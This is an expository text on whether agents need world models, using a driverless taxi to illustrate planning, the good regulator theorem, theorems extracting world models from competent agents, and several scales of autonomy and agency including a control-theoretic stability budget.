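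All four taxis may pass the van at 15 mph, and a passenger couldn't tell them apart. But if the brakes wear to half their force, a taxi needs more than 8 metres to stop from 15 mph, so that speed is no longer slow enough. The reflex rule still sets 15 mph. The planner chooses a lower speed, provided it has measured the wear and updated its model. The reflex rule therefore fails the causal test of agency as applied to brakes, and so would a planner with an outdated model.

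### Planning with a model

Model-predictive control is a widely used engineering method for planning of this kind. The controller first estimates the taxi's position and speed, where the van is, and how much of the pavement the van hides. It then uses a model to predict what would follow from each of many possible sequences of commands for the next few seconds. It discards any sequence that would break a fixed limit, such as staying on the road, and scores the others for delay, discomfort and danger. It picks the sequence with the best score but carries out only the first command, perhaps a tenth of a second of gentle braking. Then it updates its estimates and makes a new plan. This constant replanning limits the damage from errors in the model. If the taxi slows less than predicted, the next plan starts from its actual speed.

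Suppose the designers set a penalty of one point for each second of delay and a million points for hitting someone. The taxi covers the 20 metres around the van in 1.8 seconds at 25 mph and 3.0 seconds at 15 mph, so slowing down adds 1.2 points. The expected penalty for staying at 25 mph is a million points multiplied by the probability that somebody steps out too late for the taxi to stop. If slowing removes that danger, it is the better choice whenever the probability is above about one in 800,000. The planner needs no rule about vans, and it would also slow for a hedge if its model included the possibility of a person behind it. If the model treated hidden space as empty, the planner would keep the taxi at 25 mph.

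Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two processes that this planner combines. A selection process can try many options, compare the results and keep the best. A control process acts directly in the world and can't undo its actions. Searching for a plan is selection, and driving is control. A thermostat only controls, and so does a frozen learned policy, although its training was a selection process. Selection needs a way to try options. A training program can simulate thousands of crashes, but a taxi on a real street can safely try a dangerous option only in a model.

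### The case for using the world itself

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot doesn't need a model of its surroundings because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues describe his position as the view that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without learning explicit representations. Brooks built robots from layers of such loops. A stored model can be wrong or out of date, whereas a robot that looks again at every moment has current information. Accurate models of real systems can also be extremely hard to learn, and errors in the model limit how well a planner performs. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that later systems without explicit models have handled a wide range of tasks, which largely supports Brooks's view.

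The parked van is a difficult case for this argument because the taxi's sensors can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind it. A designer who agreed with Brooks could give the taxi a reflex to slow down beside vans, or have it steer toward the middle of the road so that its sensors detect anyone behind the van sooner. Either might work as well as a planner on this street, with less computation.

These replies are less convincing when the taxi meets unforeseen hazards or receives goals it wasn't trained for. A designer can't write a separate reflex for each one. A learned policy might generalise to them without a model, or it might do so because it had learned a model that its designers didn't build in. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence of such implicit models, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) has a section on language models as implicit world models.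 Brooks's argument therefore leaves open whether a system can become general without acquiring a model.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator here is a controller that keeps some outcome steady. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) calls the theorem the classical statement of the view that agents need models. Taken literally, Conant and Ashby's wording would mean that even a thermostat has to be a model of the room.

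The theorem proves only that a best regulator with no needless randomness gives one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model. They count regulation as good when the outcome has low entropy, which means it is predictable. The state and the response together produce the outcome, so varying the response to the same state can only spread the outcomes out or leave them as they were.

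Richens and colleagues object that the mapping could give the same response to every state, a point that John Wentworth also discusses in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). A taxi parked with its brakes on holds its speed at zero whatever the traffic does, and no regulator could make that speed more predictable. By the theorem's standard, this taxi is a model of the traffic, even though it contains no information about the traffic.

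Wentworth repairs the theorem by separating what the regulator observes from what it has to do. The regulator first receives information about the system and stores some of it in memory. It then learns which of many tasks it faces, and must act on the memory and the task alone. If two sets of observations imply different probabilities for the state of the system, and the range of tasks is rich enough, some task will require different responses to them, so the memory must distinguish them. Under these conditions, the smallest memory that permits the best choice in every task is equivalent to the full set of probabilities. For example, a taxi that may have to decide whether to overtake, stop or turn around, and doesn't learn which decision it faces until the van has blocked its view, has to remember how likely it is that someone is behind the van.

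The repaired theorem relies on the variety of tasks to show that the regulator has beliefs about the current state. It does not show that the regulator can predict the outcome of each action.

### Recovering a model from choices

Richens and colleagues use a variety of goals to obtain that further result. In their paper, a world model is an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that these probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal as an input, and its policy is deterministic.

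A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

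In the proof, a tester infers the probabilities from the agent's choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that each time a taxi edges forward at a certain junction, it merges with probability 0.3. The tester, who doesn't know this number, asks the taxi either to flash its left indicator and then merge at most *k* times in its next ten attempts, or to flash its right indicator and then merge more than *k* times. The outcome of each attempt depends on the other drivers, so the taxi's only important decision is which indicator to flash.

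When *k* is 2, "more than two" has a probability of 0.62 and "at most two" has 0.38, so a competent taxi flashes right. When *k* is 3, "at most three" has a probability of 0.65, so it flashes left. The tester raises *k* until the taxi switches, subtracts one half from that value and divides by the number of attempts. Here the taxi switches at 3, so the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. With a hundred attempts, it would switch at 30, and the estimate would be 0.295. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the tester can recover the whole model without watching traffic or inspecting the taxi's software.

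A less competent taxi makes the switch less informative. If its failure rate is one half, it may pick the less likely alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.15 to 0.35.

Theorem 1 gives a general limit on the error. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, then for any *n* greater than 1,

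|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (*δ* = 0.9) also has a limit of about 0.07 at depth 1,001. Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents can't be built without a model, because training an agent to succeed at long tasks amounts to giving it one.

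The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the error limit at depth 101 with *δ* = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The taxi could therefore treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would require a depth of about 22,000. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with finite horizons need not learn such unlikely transitions. But the pedestrian behind the van is this kind of event, and the planner described earlier needed to recognise probabilities near one in a million.

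### Agents with only immediate goals

An agent that cares only about the next step does not need to encode a model. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that makes the best possible choice for every goal that its first action must achieve immediately. For each goal, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. The researchers show that its choices can't be used to infer any limit on a transition probability. The same choices would be optimal in a world where every action had the same effect, because every choice would then be equally good. In that world, any given outcome could have any probability from 0 to 1.

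That world is unusual because nothing the agent does makes any difference. If we assume there are no ties, the agent's choices show that one action is more likely than another to produce an outcome, but not how likely. A driver can know that steering left is the best way back to the centre of the lane without knowing whether it works 60% or 99% of the time. The difference matters when she has to choose between a plan that relies on steering left fifty times and a plan that avoids it.

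*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this question to the good regulator theorem. Trivial or constant policies can be enough for immediate control, but they fail when a task requires coordination over many steps.

### Testing the extraction

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, using ten agents with different data for each amount of experience. They then applied a simplified version of the extraction procedure to the agents, with goals of increasing depth.

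More experience and deeper goals both improved the recovered models. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error in a transition probability was 0.171 with the shallowest goals and 0.155 with the deepest. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031, and most of that improvement came by depth 50, where the error was 0.034. Deeper goals probably helped the 500-step agents less because those agents had learned less about their surroundings, which limited how much could be recovered.

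Every agent violated the theorem's assumptions. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered accurate models from agents with low average failure rates, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

These agents already had explicit models, which they learned from experience and used to choose their actions. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't test the more surprising prediction, that an agent built without a model will still contain one. A more direct test would apply the procedure to a network trained only by trial and error.

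Nayebi offers a theoretical explanation for the success with average performance. He replaces the worst-case requirement with a low average shortfall over a specified family of either-or bets, and he allows random policies. Part of the resulting error limit shrinks as the bets cover more attempts, but another part is proportional to the average shortfall and doesn't shrink, so bets that cover more attempts can't fully make up for an agent that often bets wrongly.

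### New goals and changed surroundings

An agent may also have to cope with changes in the world itself, a case Richens and Everitt studied in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* summarises the result, an agent that stays close to the best achievable performance across a family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The intuition, according to *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, is that to keep achieving a result while other things change, an agent has to take into account whatever directly influences the result, then whatever influences those influences, and so on.

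Adapting to a changed world requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a taxi has learned that wet roads and poor grip occur together. Predicting how the pair will change may be enough for planning in its usual city. But if the council lays a surface that grips well when wet, the taxi can adapt only if it has also learned that the water caused the poor grip, and how. Richens and colleagues show that transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

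Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of the odds of each action's outcomes doesn't always settle what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. Suppose the taxi merges 30% of the time when it edges forward slowly and 50% of the time when it edges forward quickly. If it tries slowly and fails, the chance that a quick attempt would have worked on that occasion could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, depending on how often drivers who yield to a slow approach would also yield to a quick one. A system can plan well without knowing this chance, so competence doesn't guarantee every kind of understanding that people associate with a model.

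### When the agent can't see everything

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, which a taxi beside a parked van does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent could always achieve at least half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin between the two alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing. At depth 101, with *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error limit rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

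Cifuentes calls the result on partial observability somewhat counterintuitive because it covers even an agent to which all states look alike. It can cover such an agent because the goals refer to the true states of the world, whether or not the agent can see them. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In his proof, a best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. This works because there is no deadline, so random moves will eventually produce the required attempts. The agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

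This explains an apparent conflict with Nayebi, who argues that low regret under partial observability does not alone reveal the hidden transition probabilities. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations for every action, so goals about observations can't be used to distinguish them. Nayebi's theorems require only that the agent's memory distinguish histories that imply different things about what it will observe. Suppose one taxi saw a child walk behind the van and another saw nobody. Their camera images may now be identical, but they need different memories if their goals depend on predicting who will appear. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also obtains a model of the observations. It assumes that a tester can return the agent, at least approximately, to an earlier situation and question it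 again.

A self-driving taxi may need only a model of its observations. It doesn't need to model what is behind a van if that will never affect anything it senses or does.

### How much competence the proof requires

The most direct published criticism concerns the requirement that one failure rate hold for every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal, deterministic policy that consults only the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 once the goals are deep enough. For example, if a policy performs one sub-task at 99% of the best achievable success rate, its success rate on a goal that repeats the sub-task 69 times is about half the best achievable. With 460 repetitions, it falls to about 1% of the best achievable.

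This doesn't refute Theorem 1, which applies only to agents that meet the condition at a particular depth. But it undermines the suggestion that greater depth can make the model as accurate as we like. Among policies of the kind that Lu and colleagues consider, only an optimal one can keep meeting the condition as the depth grows without limit.

Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. A driving agent can then count as knowing how its brakes work even if it is very bad at merging. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, their error limit is about 0.08 at depth 11 and 0.04 at depth 101, well below the earlier limits, although it levels off near 0.03 however deep the goals become. Unlike the original procedure, theirs takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent's choices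 against it, so a tester must already know that part of the world. This makes the method more useful for checking what an agent knows than for learning about the world from an agent that knows more than we do.

The original proof also needs fewer goals than its statement suggests, because for each transition it uses only a small set of either-or goals, one for each value of *k*. Even so, the small environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so fifty goals for each would make 100,000. People also don't give systems goals like these in practice, such as telling a taxi to flash an indicator and then merge at most three times out of ten.

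Streets also violate the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. If the taxi hits the pedestrian, no sequence of actions restores the situation before the crash. The either-or method depends on returning to the same situation and trying again, so it doesn't apply to the outcomes that matter most in traffic. A theorem for irreversible worlds would need another way to find out what an agent expects from an action it can take only once.

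### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning. "Contain" would therefore be more accurate than "need" in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). An enormous table listing the best first action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, and a tester could extract the same probabilities from it, but an agent using the table would look up each action without predicting anything.

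Evidence that a system uses a model has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on the system's internal workings. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, look for internal activity that represents some feature of the world, then alter it and see whether the system acts as if the feature had changed. If engineers altered the part of a taxi's driving network that represented a pedestrian's position, and the taxi swerved to avoid the new position, that would be good evidence of use. Richens and colleagues warn that using such experiments to show that a model exists risks circular reasoning, because researchers assume that the agent will adapt correctly to the altered model. The warning has less force when researchers are testing whether the system uses a model, because the taxi might ignore the alteration, which would be evidence against use.

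### What this means for the narrow definition

According to the theorems, any system that can achieve a wide range of long-term goals will contain the relevant information about its surroundings. For such systems, the narrow definition's requirement that an agent have a model is almost redundant. A critic therefore can't dismiss a capable learned policy as a bundle of reflexes just because nobody gave it a model. But the definition also requires an agent to act on its model, which the theorems don't address.

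They also don't show that every agent needs a model. Richens and colleagues define a general agent by its competence at many goals and prove that any agent with this competence has a model. The proof doesn't contradict a different definition that counts a thermostat as an agent. A system can also have a model without being an agent, as the navigation app does.

A definition can also simply require a model. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, hold that an agent's actions must follow rationally from its world model and be explainable by its beliefs and desires. The agent must have some belief about the world, but the belief needn't be correct. A taxi that planned carefully with a very inaccurate map could meet this requirement even if it never reached its destination. The theorems wouldn't apply to that taxi, because they show that successful agents have accurate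 models. The narrow definition doesn't specify how accurate the model must be, and it probably shouldn't set a high standard, since people who act on false beliefs are still agents.

The theorems don't apply to a lane-keeping controller either, but for a different reason. A simple one measures the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane, multiplies each by a fixed number and steers by the sum. It accepts no goals beyond its set point, so a tester can't offer it either-or choices. It can do its single job well for hours, though all it encodes about the effects of steering is two numbers that an engineer chose. The narrow definition excludes it, and the proofs give no reason to include it.

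Another lane-keeper might use model-predictive control and simulate several steering angles before choosing one. On an ordinary road the two could drive identically, so we can't tell from good performance whether a single-purpose device has a model. Only the lane-keeper that plans could be an agent under the narrow definition, or under a definition based on choosing actions for their expected effects.

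The whole taxi is somewhere between a lane-keeper and the general agents of the theorem. Its ability to reach thousands of addresses is good evidence that something in it encodes the layout of the streets. But Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Years of successful trips to the airport may show that a taxi has a model of the roads, but they reveal almost nothing about whether it models the possibility of a person behind a parked van.

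## In what sense do autonomy and agency come in degrees?

Most people would call a driverless taxi more autonomous than a thermostat, and more of an agent, even though the thermostat needs less help. Researchers have proposed several scales for comparing systems. Some measure how much a person is involved in the system's operation. Others measure how difficult the system's task is, how it makes its choices, or how much of its own control rule it can change. The same machine can rank near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

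### How much a person takes part

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It describes ten levels of dividing the work between a human and a computer. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, summarise the lowest levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, and at level 3 it also recommends one. At level 4 the computer selects an action and the human chooses whether to perform it. The human's part keeps shrinking up to level 10, where the computer does the whole job without direction.

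A navigation app that lists three routes is at level 2, and one that also highlights the fastest is at level 3. These levels can understate the computer's influence. If the app has left out every route past the driver's favourite café, its selection of routes may matter more than the driver's choice among them.

Each level describes how a person and a machine divide one task, so a machine that makes many kinds of decision needs many ratings. A driverless taxi brakes for a pedestrian at level 10, because nobody has time to approve it. If the taxi must wait for a remote assistant to confirm before it crosses a solid line, that decision belongs near the middle of the scale, and an average of the two ratings wouldn't describe either decision.

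Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same language model, tools and request, in which a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting search terms.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
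- As a consultant, the user gives advice and requests changes, but the agent plans and does the work.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
- As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise affect the work.

Because one piece of software could run at any of these levels, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability.

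The test they propose measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, whereas the definition concerns how much help its design calls for. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a target success rate, testers gradually increase a user's involvement, letting the user first approve its actions, then advise it, and so on until it reaches the target. The least involvement it needs determines its level. A poor agent that its developers leave unattended would therefore get a low rating, although it has high autonomy by the definition. It would be useful to know both, because an agent that runs without a user but succeeds only with a collaborator is a cause for concern.

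Neighbouring levels can also differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a single approval to do so pose similar risks. They also leave open how to stop users from approving requests without reading them.

### How much a system can cope with

Neither of these scales accounts for how hard the task is. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all the goals, despite all the uncertainties, without outside intervention. *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (Antsaklis and Rahnama, 2018) had already defined autonomy this way. Uncertainty is essential because engineers with perfect knowledge of a machine and its surroundings could program every command in advance.

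Antsaklis expresses the level of autonomy as a product,

*L* = *M*<sub>G</sub> × *M*<sub>U</sub>,

where *M*<sub>G</sub> measures the number, complexity and importance of the goals, and *M*<sub>U</sub> measures the size, frequency and number of the uncertainties.

He compares an airport train with a car. The train runs on rails that nobody is likely to cross, and most of its surprises come from passengers getting on and off. Even a car that never leaves its lane has to deal with traffic lights, pedestrians, bad weather and other drivers who cut in. Both might run without a driver, but the car would be more autonomous. The thermostat scores low because it has one goal and few uncertainties.

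We can sometimes tell which of two systems is more autonomous without assigning numbers. An ordinary cruise control fails when a hill is too steep. One that uses a camera to detect a steep hill ahead and changes gear in time can hold its speed on every road the ordinary one can manage and on some it can't, so it is more autonomous. But if one driverless taxi serves a whole city only in dry weather, and another drives in snow but only downtown, which is more autonomous depends on how much weight we give to handling snow and to covering the whole city.

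Only the order of the scores should be taken seriously, because the numbers themselves don't mean much. In an appendix, Antsaklis applies his formula to the car industry's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). He assumes the goals are the same at every level and scores them 10. With uncertainty scores of 8 for level 4 and 10 for level 5, their autonomy scores are 80 and 100. He also offers a version that divides the goals by the outside intervention they require. One set of intervention scores gives the same results, but with another set he suggests, level 4 scores 5 and level 5 still scores 100. Level 4 is therefore either four-fifths or one-twentieth as autonomous as level 5, although the order of the levels is the same both times.

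Measuring autonomy by intervention instead of uncertainty also assumes that the two are inversely proportional. This is reasonable for two systems in the same conditions. For example, Antsaklis compares a simple thermostat, which needs someone to change the set point when people go out or go to bed, with a smart one that uses occupancy sensors. The assumption works badly for the airport train, which needs little intervention because the rails have removed most of the uncertainty. The train therefore counts as highly autonomous when measured by intervention but not when measured by uncertainty.

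Antsaklis deliberately excludes how a system achieves its goals from his measure of autonomy. A very long list of reflexes could score as high as a planner, so the measure can't show whether a system is an agent.

### How a system makes its choices

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* sets three conditions for what it calls functional agency. A system must generate actions that serve some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes so that it keeps performing well. The objective can come from someone else. Each condition has grades:

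| Condition | Lowest grade | Middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating actions | Reactive: uses only the current input | Stateful: uses a running summary of its situation | Epistemic: uses flexible knowledge and beliefs |
| Modelling outcomes | Association: knows what tends to occur together | Intervention: knows what an action will cause | Counterfactual: can imagine what a different past action would have caused |
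| Adapting | Contextual: behaves differently in different conditions | Parametric: adjusts the numbers in its rule after feedback | Reflective: evaluates and changes how it learns |

The thermostat is reactive and fails the other two conditions, so it has no functional agency. The paper grades an autonomous car as stateful, interventional and contextual. A robotic gripper gets the same grades except for adaptation, which is parametric because the gripper can revise its grip after failures. By these grades, a gripper that handles one kind of box in a factory has more agency than a car that can cross a city. The scale does not measure the breadth of a system's goals, which is central to Antsaklis's scale.

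The lowest grade of adaptation, contextual adaptation, is weaker than the adaptation condition itself, because a system can qualify without responding to changes in what its actions lead to. For example, a car with a fixed rule to slow down in rain adapts contextually because it behaves differently in wet and dry weather. But it would still slow down in rain if the road were given a new surface that gripped better when wet.

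The paper's grades for language models can also be disputed. It places their knowledge of outcomes at the level of association, but a model that clicks the other button when told that "save" and "delete" have been swapped seems to use some knowledge of what clicking does. The paper itself argues that a system of models, tools and people can have more functional agency than its parts.

### One taxi on four scales

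Suppose a taxi's software stays the same throughout a trip. The passenger names a destination and, if the street there is closed, approves another drop-off point. The remote assistant has to confirm any crossing of a solid line. Here is how that taxi compares with a thermostat whose owner has set the dial and left it alone:

| Scale | Thermostat | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 10 | Level 10 for most driving, near the middle for crossing a solid line |
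| Feng and colleagues | User as observer | User as approver |
| Antsaklis | One goal, few uncertainties | Many goals, many uncertainties |
| Functional agency | None | Stateful, interventional, contextual |

The thermostat comes out ahead on both scales of human involvement, and the taxi is far ahead on the others.

A change can also make the taxi more autonomous on one scale but not on another. If the company stops requiring confirmation at solid lines, the taxi rises on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It rises on Antsaklis's only if it can handle those crossings safely alone. Its level on Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't change, because they define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and the remote assistant didn't make it. If engineers instead let the taxi learn how worn its brakes are, it gains functional agency and can handle more uncertainty, but nobody's role changes.

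Which scale to use therefore depends on what we want to know. A company planning how many remote assistants to hire needs to know how often taxis request help, while a regulator deciding where taxis may drive needs to know which situations they can handle.

### Power to change one's own rule

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as runtime authority, the power to change parts of one's own control rule while operating. They consider authority over four things: the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the workflow that connects its components, and its goals. Their five levels are cumulative. The driving examples here are illustrations:

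| Level | What the system can do while operating | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a fixed rule | A cruise control always multiplies the speed error by ten |
| 2 | Adjust its parameters and build up memory | A taxi brakes earlier after it measures wear in its brakes |
| 3 | Choose among ready-made controllers, tools or strategies | It switches from a lane-keeper to a planner when it meets roadworks |
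| 4 | Rearrange how its components work together | In fog, it adds a program that estimates positions from radar and sends the results to the planner |
| 5 | Revise its goals and redesign its control | It gives up on arriving by six and tries to save enough charge to reach the depot |

In their terms, autonomy means generating commands without outside intervention under a fixed arrangement, and agency means being able to change that arrangement. A fully autonomous system with a fixed control law therefore has no agency, which is what level 1 of the hierarchy represents. A self-driving taxi with a fixed control law could drive across a city for years without help and still be at level 1.

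This definition conflicts with the idea that an agent chooses its actions for their expected effects. A planner with a fixed model and fixed penalties compares the likely results of its manoeuvres but never changes its own rule, so it has no agency in Eslami and Yu's sense. A thermostat that adjusted its own switching temperatures by a simple formula would have some agency, although it would predict nothing. Runtime authority is a good measure of how much a system can change about itself, but it doesn't measure whether the system weighs consequences.

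The definition also depends on how an engineer writes the rule down. A taxi that uses a fixed formula to adjust its braking as its brakes wear is either changing its rule or following a larger fixed one, depending on whether the engineer counts brake wear as an input. Eslami and Yu draw this line by convention, with designers deciding before deployment what counts as a parameter, a controller or a goal, and which changes the system may make. That works for a particular design, but two teams could assign different levels to the same behaviour.

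Real systems also don't have to gain these powers in order. A dispatcher's program might revise its goals every minute but be unable to adjust any parameters. Listing the powers it has would describe it better than assigning it a level.

### The stability budget

Runtime authority can make a system unstable, which means that small errors grow instead of dying away. The taxi might have two lane-keeping programs that are each safe alone. Either can bring the taxi back to the centre of its lane, though it may swing a little before it settles. If the taxi keeps switching programs before it has settled, the swings can build up until it leaves the lane.

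Eslami and Yu measure the system's deviation with a single number that is zero when the system has settled. As long as nobody changes the controller, the number shrinks at a rate of at least *γ* per second. Adaptation, delay and switching all reduce the rate that their theorem can guarantee. In their simulation, the remaining margin is

*λ* = *γ* − *L*<sub>θ</sub>*ρ* − *βτ* − (ln *ν*)/*τ*<sub>a</sub>.

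They calculate it for one stable case and one unstable case:

| Term | Meaning | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* | Rate of settling when nothing changes | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| *L*<sub>θ</sub>*ρ* | Sensitivity to parameter changes × speed of adaptation | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.120 | 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.800 |
| *βτ* | Sensitivity to delay × total delay in seconds | 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.075 | 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.500 |
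| (ln *ν*)/*τ*<sub>a</sub> | Largest jump at a switch, spread over the seconds between switches | (ln 2.2)/4.0 = 0.197 | (ln 2.2)/0.4 = 1.971 |
| *λ* | Remaining margin | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The stable case is therefore 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217. Over four seconds, the deviation still shrinks to about 19% of its starting value despite adaptation and delay. A switch may then multiply it by 2.2, to 42%, and the next four seconds start from there, so the deviation keeps falling. In the unstable case, by the same calculation, it could grow more than sixfold every 0.4 seconds. When Eslami and Yu ran the two simulations, the stable case settled and the unstable one diverged.

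The full theorem also subtracts a term for gradual changes to goals and other parts of the design, and it counts controller switches separately from workflow changes. The simulation leaves out the term for gradual changes. Each switch in the simulation changes the controller and the workflow together, so one term covers both.

A positive margin guarantees stability if the theorem's assumptions hold, but a negative margin doesn't prove instability. For example, suppose a taxi switches rapidly between two identical controllers, and a cautious engineer allows for a jump of 2.2 at every switch. The calculated margin could be far below zero even though the switching would have no effect on the car.

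Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the margin is a reliable early indicator of instability. Two cases are weak evidence for that, especially because the unstable one is extreme. Its adaptation term alone is more than four times *γ*, and its switching term alone is more than three times *γ*. Cases with a margin close to zero would be more informative. For instance, with the stable case's adaptation and delay, the margin reaches zero when the switches are about 1.9 seconds apart.

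Eslami and Yu did look for a stability boundary in a simpler setting, without adaptation or delay. In that setting, the theorem guarantees stability if switches are more than (ln 2.2)/0.609, or 1.30 seconds, apart on average. They report the boundary in their simulations as about 1.2 seconds in the text but about 1.35 seconds in a caption. The lower figure fits the theorem, because a system can remain stable somewhat beyond what a sufficient condition guarantees, but the higher one would mean that the system is unstable at 1.32 seconds, where the theorem guarantees stability.

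That wouldn't refute the theorem, because the simulation doesn't seem to meet its assumptions. The value 0.609 comes from the slower of the two controllers and omits a term in the simulated system that depends on the system's earlier state. With zero delay, that term becomes part of the present dynamics, and the published matrices give a slowest settling rate of about 0.10, or 0.20 for a measure that uses squared deviations. The simulation illustrates how the budget works, but its positive margin doesn't certify the simulated system.

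Different kinds of runtime authority would use up a shared margin even if these figures were different. Engineers can limit how much of that margin switching uses by requiring strong evidence before the system switches back. Suppose a score between −1 and 1 shows which of two controllers looks better. The taxi adopts one when the score reaches 0.5 and the other when it falls to −0.5. If the score can't change faster than 0.25 per second, at least four seconds must pass between switches. A furnace that runs until the room is slightly warmer than the target avoids constant switching in the same way.

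The budget depends on how fast and how often a system uses its authority, not on its level of autonomy. A taxi that is allowed to revise its goals but does so once a day could use less of the margin than one that constantly adjusts its brakes.

Layers that share the margin also have to coordinate. With *γ* at 0.609, a speed controller whose adaptation uses 0.35 is within the budget on its own, and so is a planner whose switching uses 0.35. Together they exceed it by 0.091. Eslami and Yu therefore suggest that the layers share a budget or that a supervisor regulate them jointly.

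### Separate axes for autonomy and agency

If autonomy and agency can vary separately, a chart with two axes should describe a vehicle better than a single scale. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a chart, with nine main combinations of low, medium and high autonomy and agency. It treats autonomy as carrying out tasks under internal rules, and agency as interpreting goals, reasoning about alternatives and adapting. A driverless shuttle that follows a fixed route has high autonomy and low agency. A car with a human at the wheel can have low autonomy and high agency if its software works out what the driver wants, plans the day's errands and suggests what to do next.

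Yu and Eslami worked on both papers, but the agency levels in this one are quite different:

| Vehicle agency level | Examples that Yu and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| 0: Non-agentic | Basic cruise control, automated emergency braking |
| 1: Context-aware | Rerouting around traffic, adaptive cruise control |
| 2: Dialogic | Responding to "take me to a quiet place" |
| 3: Adaptive | Explaining a detour, negotiating stops on a shared ride |
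| 4: Ethical, social and reflective | Scheduling its own repairs, reporting road damage to the city |

A cruise control that adjusts its own parameters would be at level 2 on Eslami and Yu's scale, but no higher than level 1 here, because it can't hold a conversation.

Yu and colleagues call the two axes "orthogonal", meaning that a vehicle can be high on one and low on the other. The shuttle and the human-driven car are examples, but only if the autonomy axis covers driving alone. A car that books its own repairs without asking anyone is operating without intervention, even if a human does all the driving. If the axis also covered errands, a vehicle at the highest agency level would need a good deal of autonomy.

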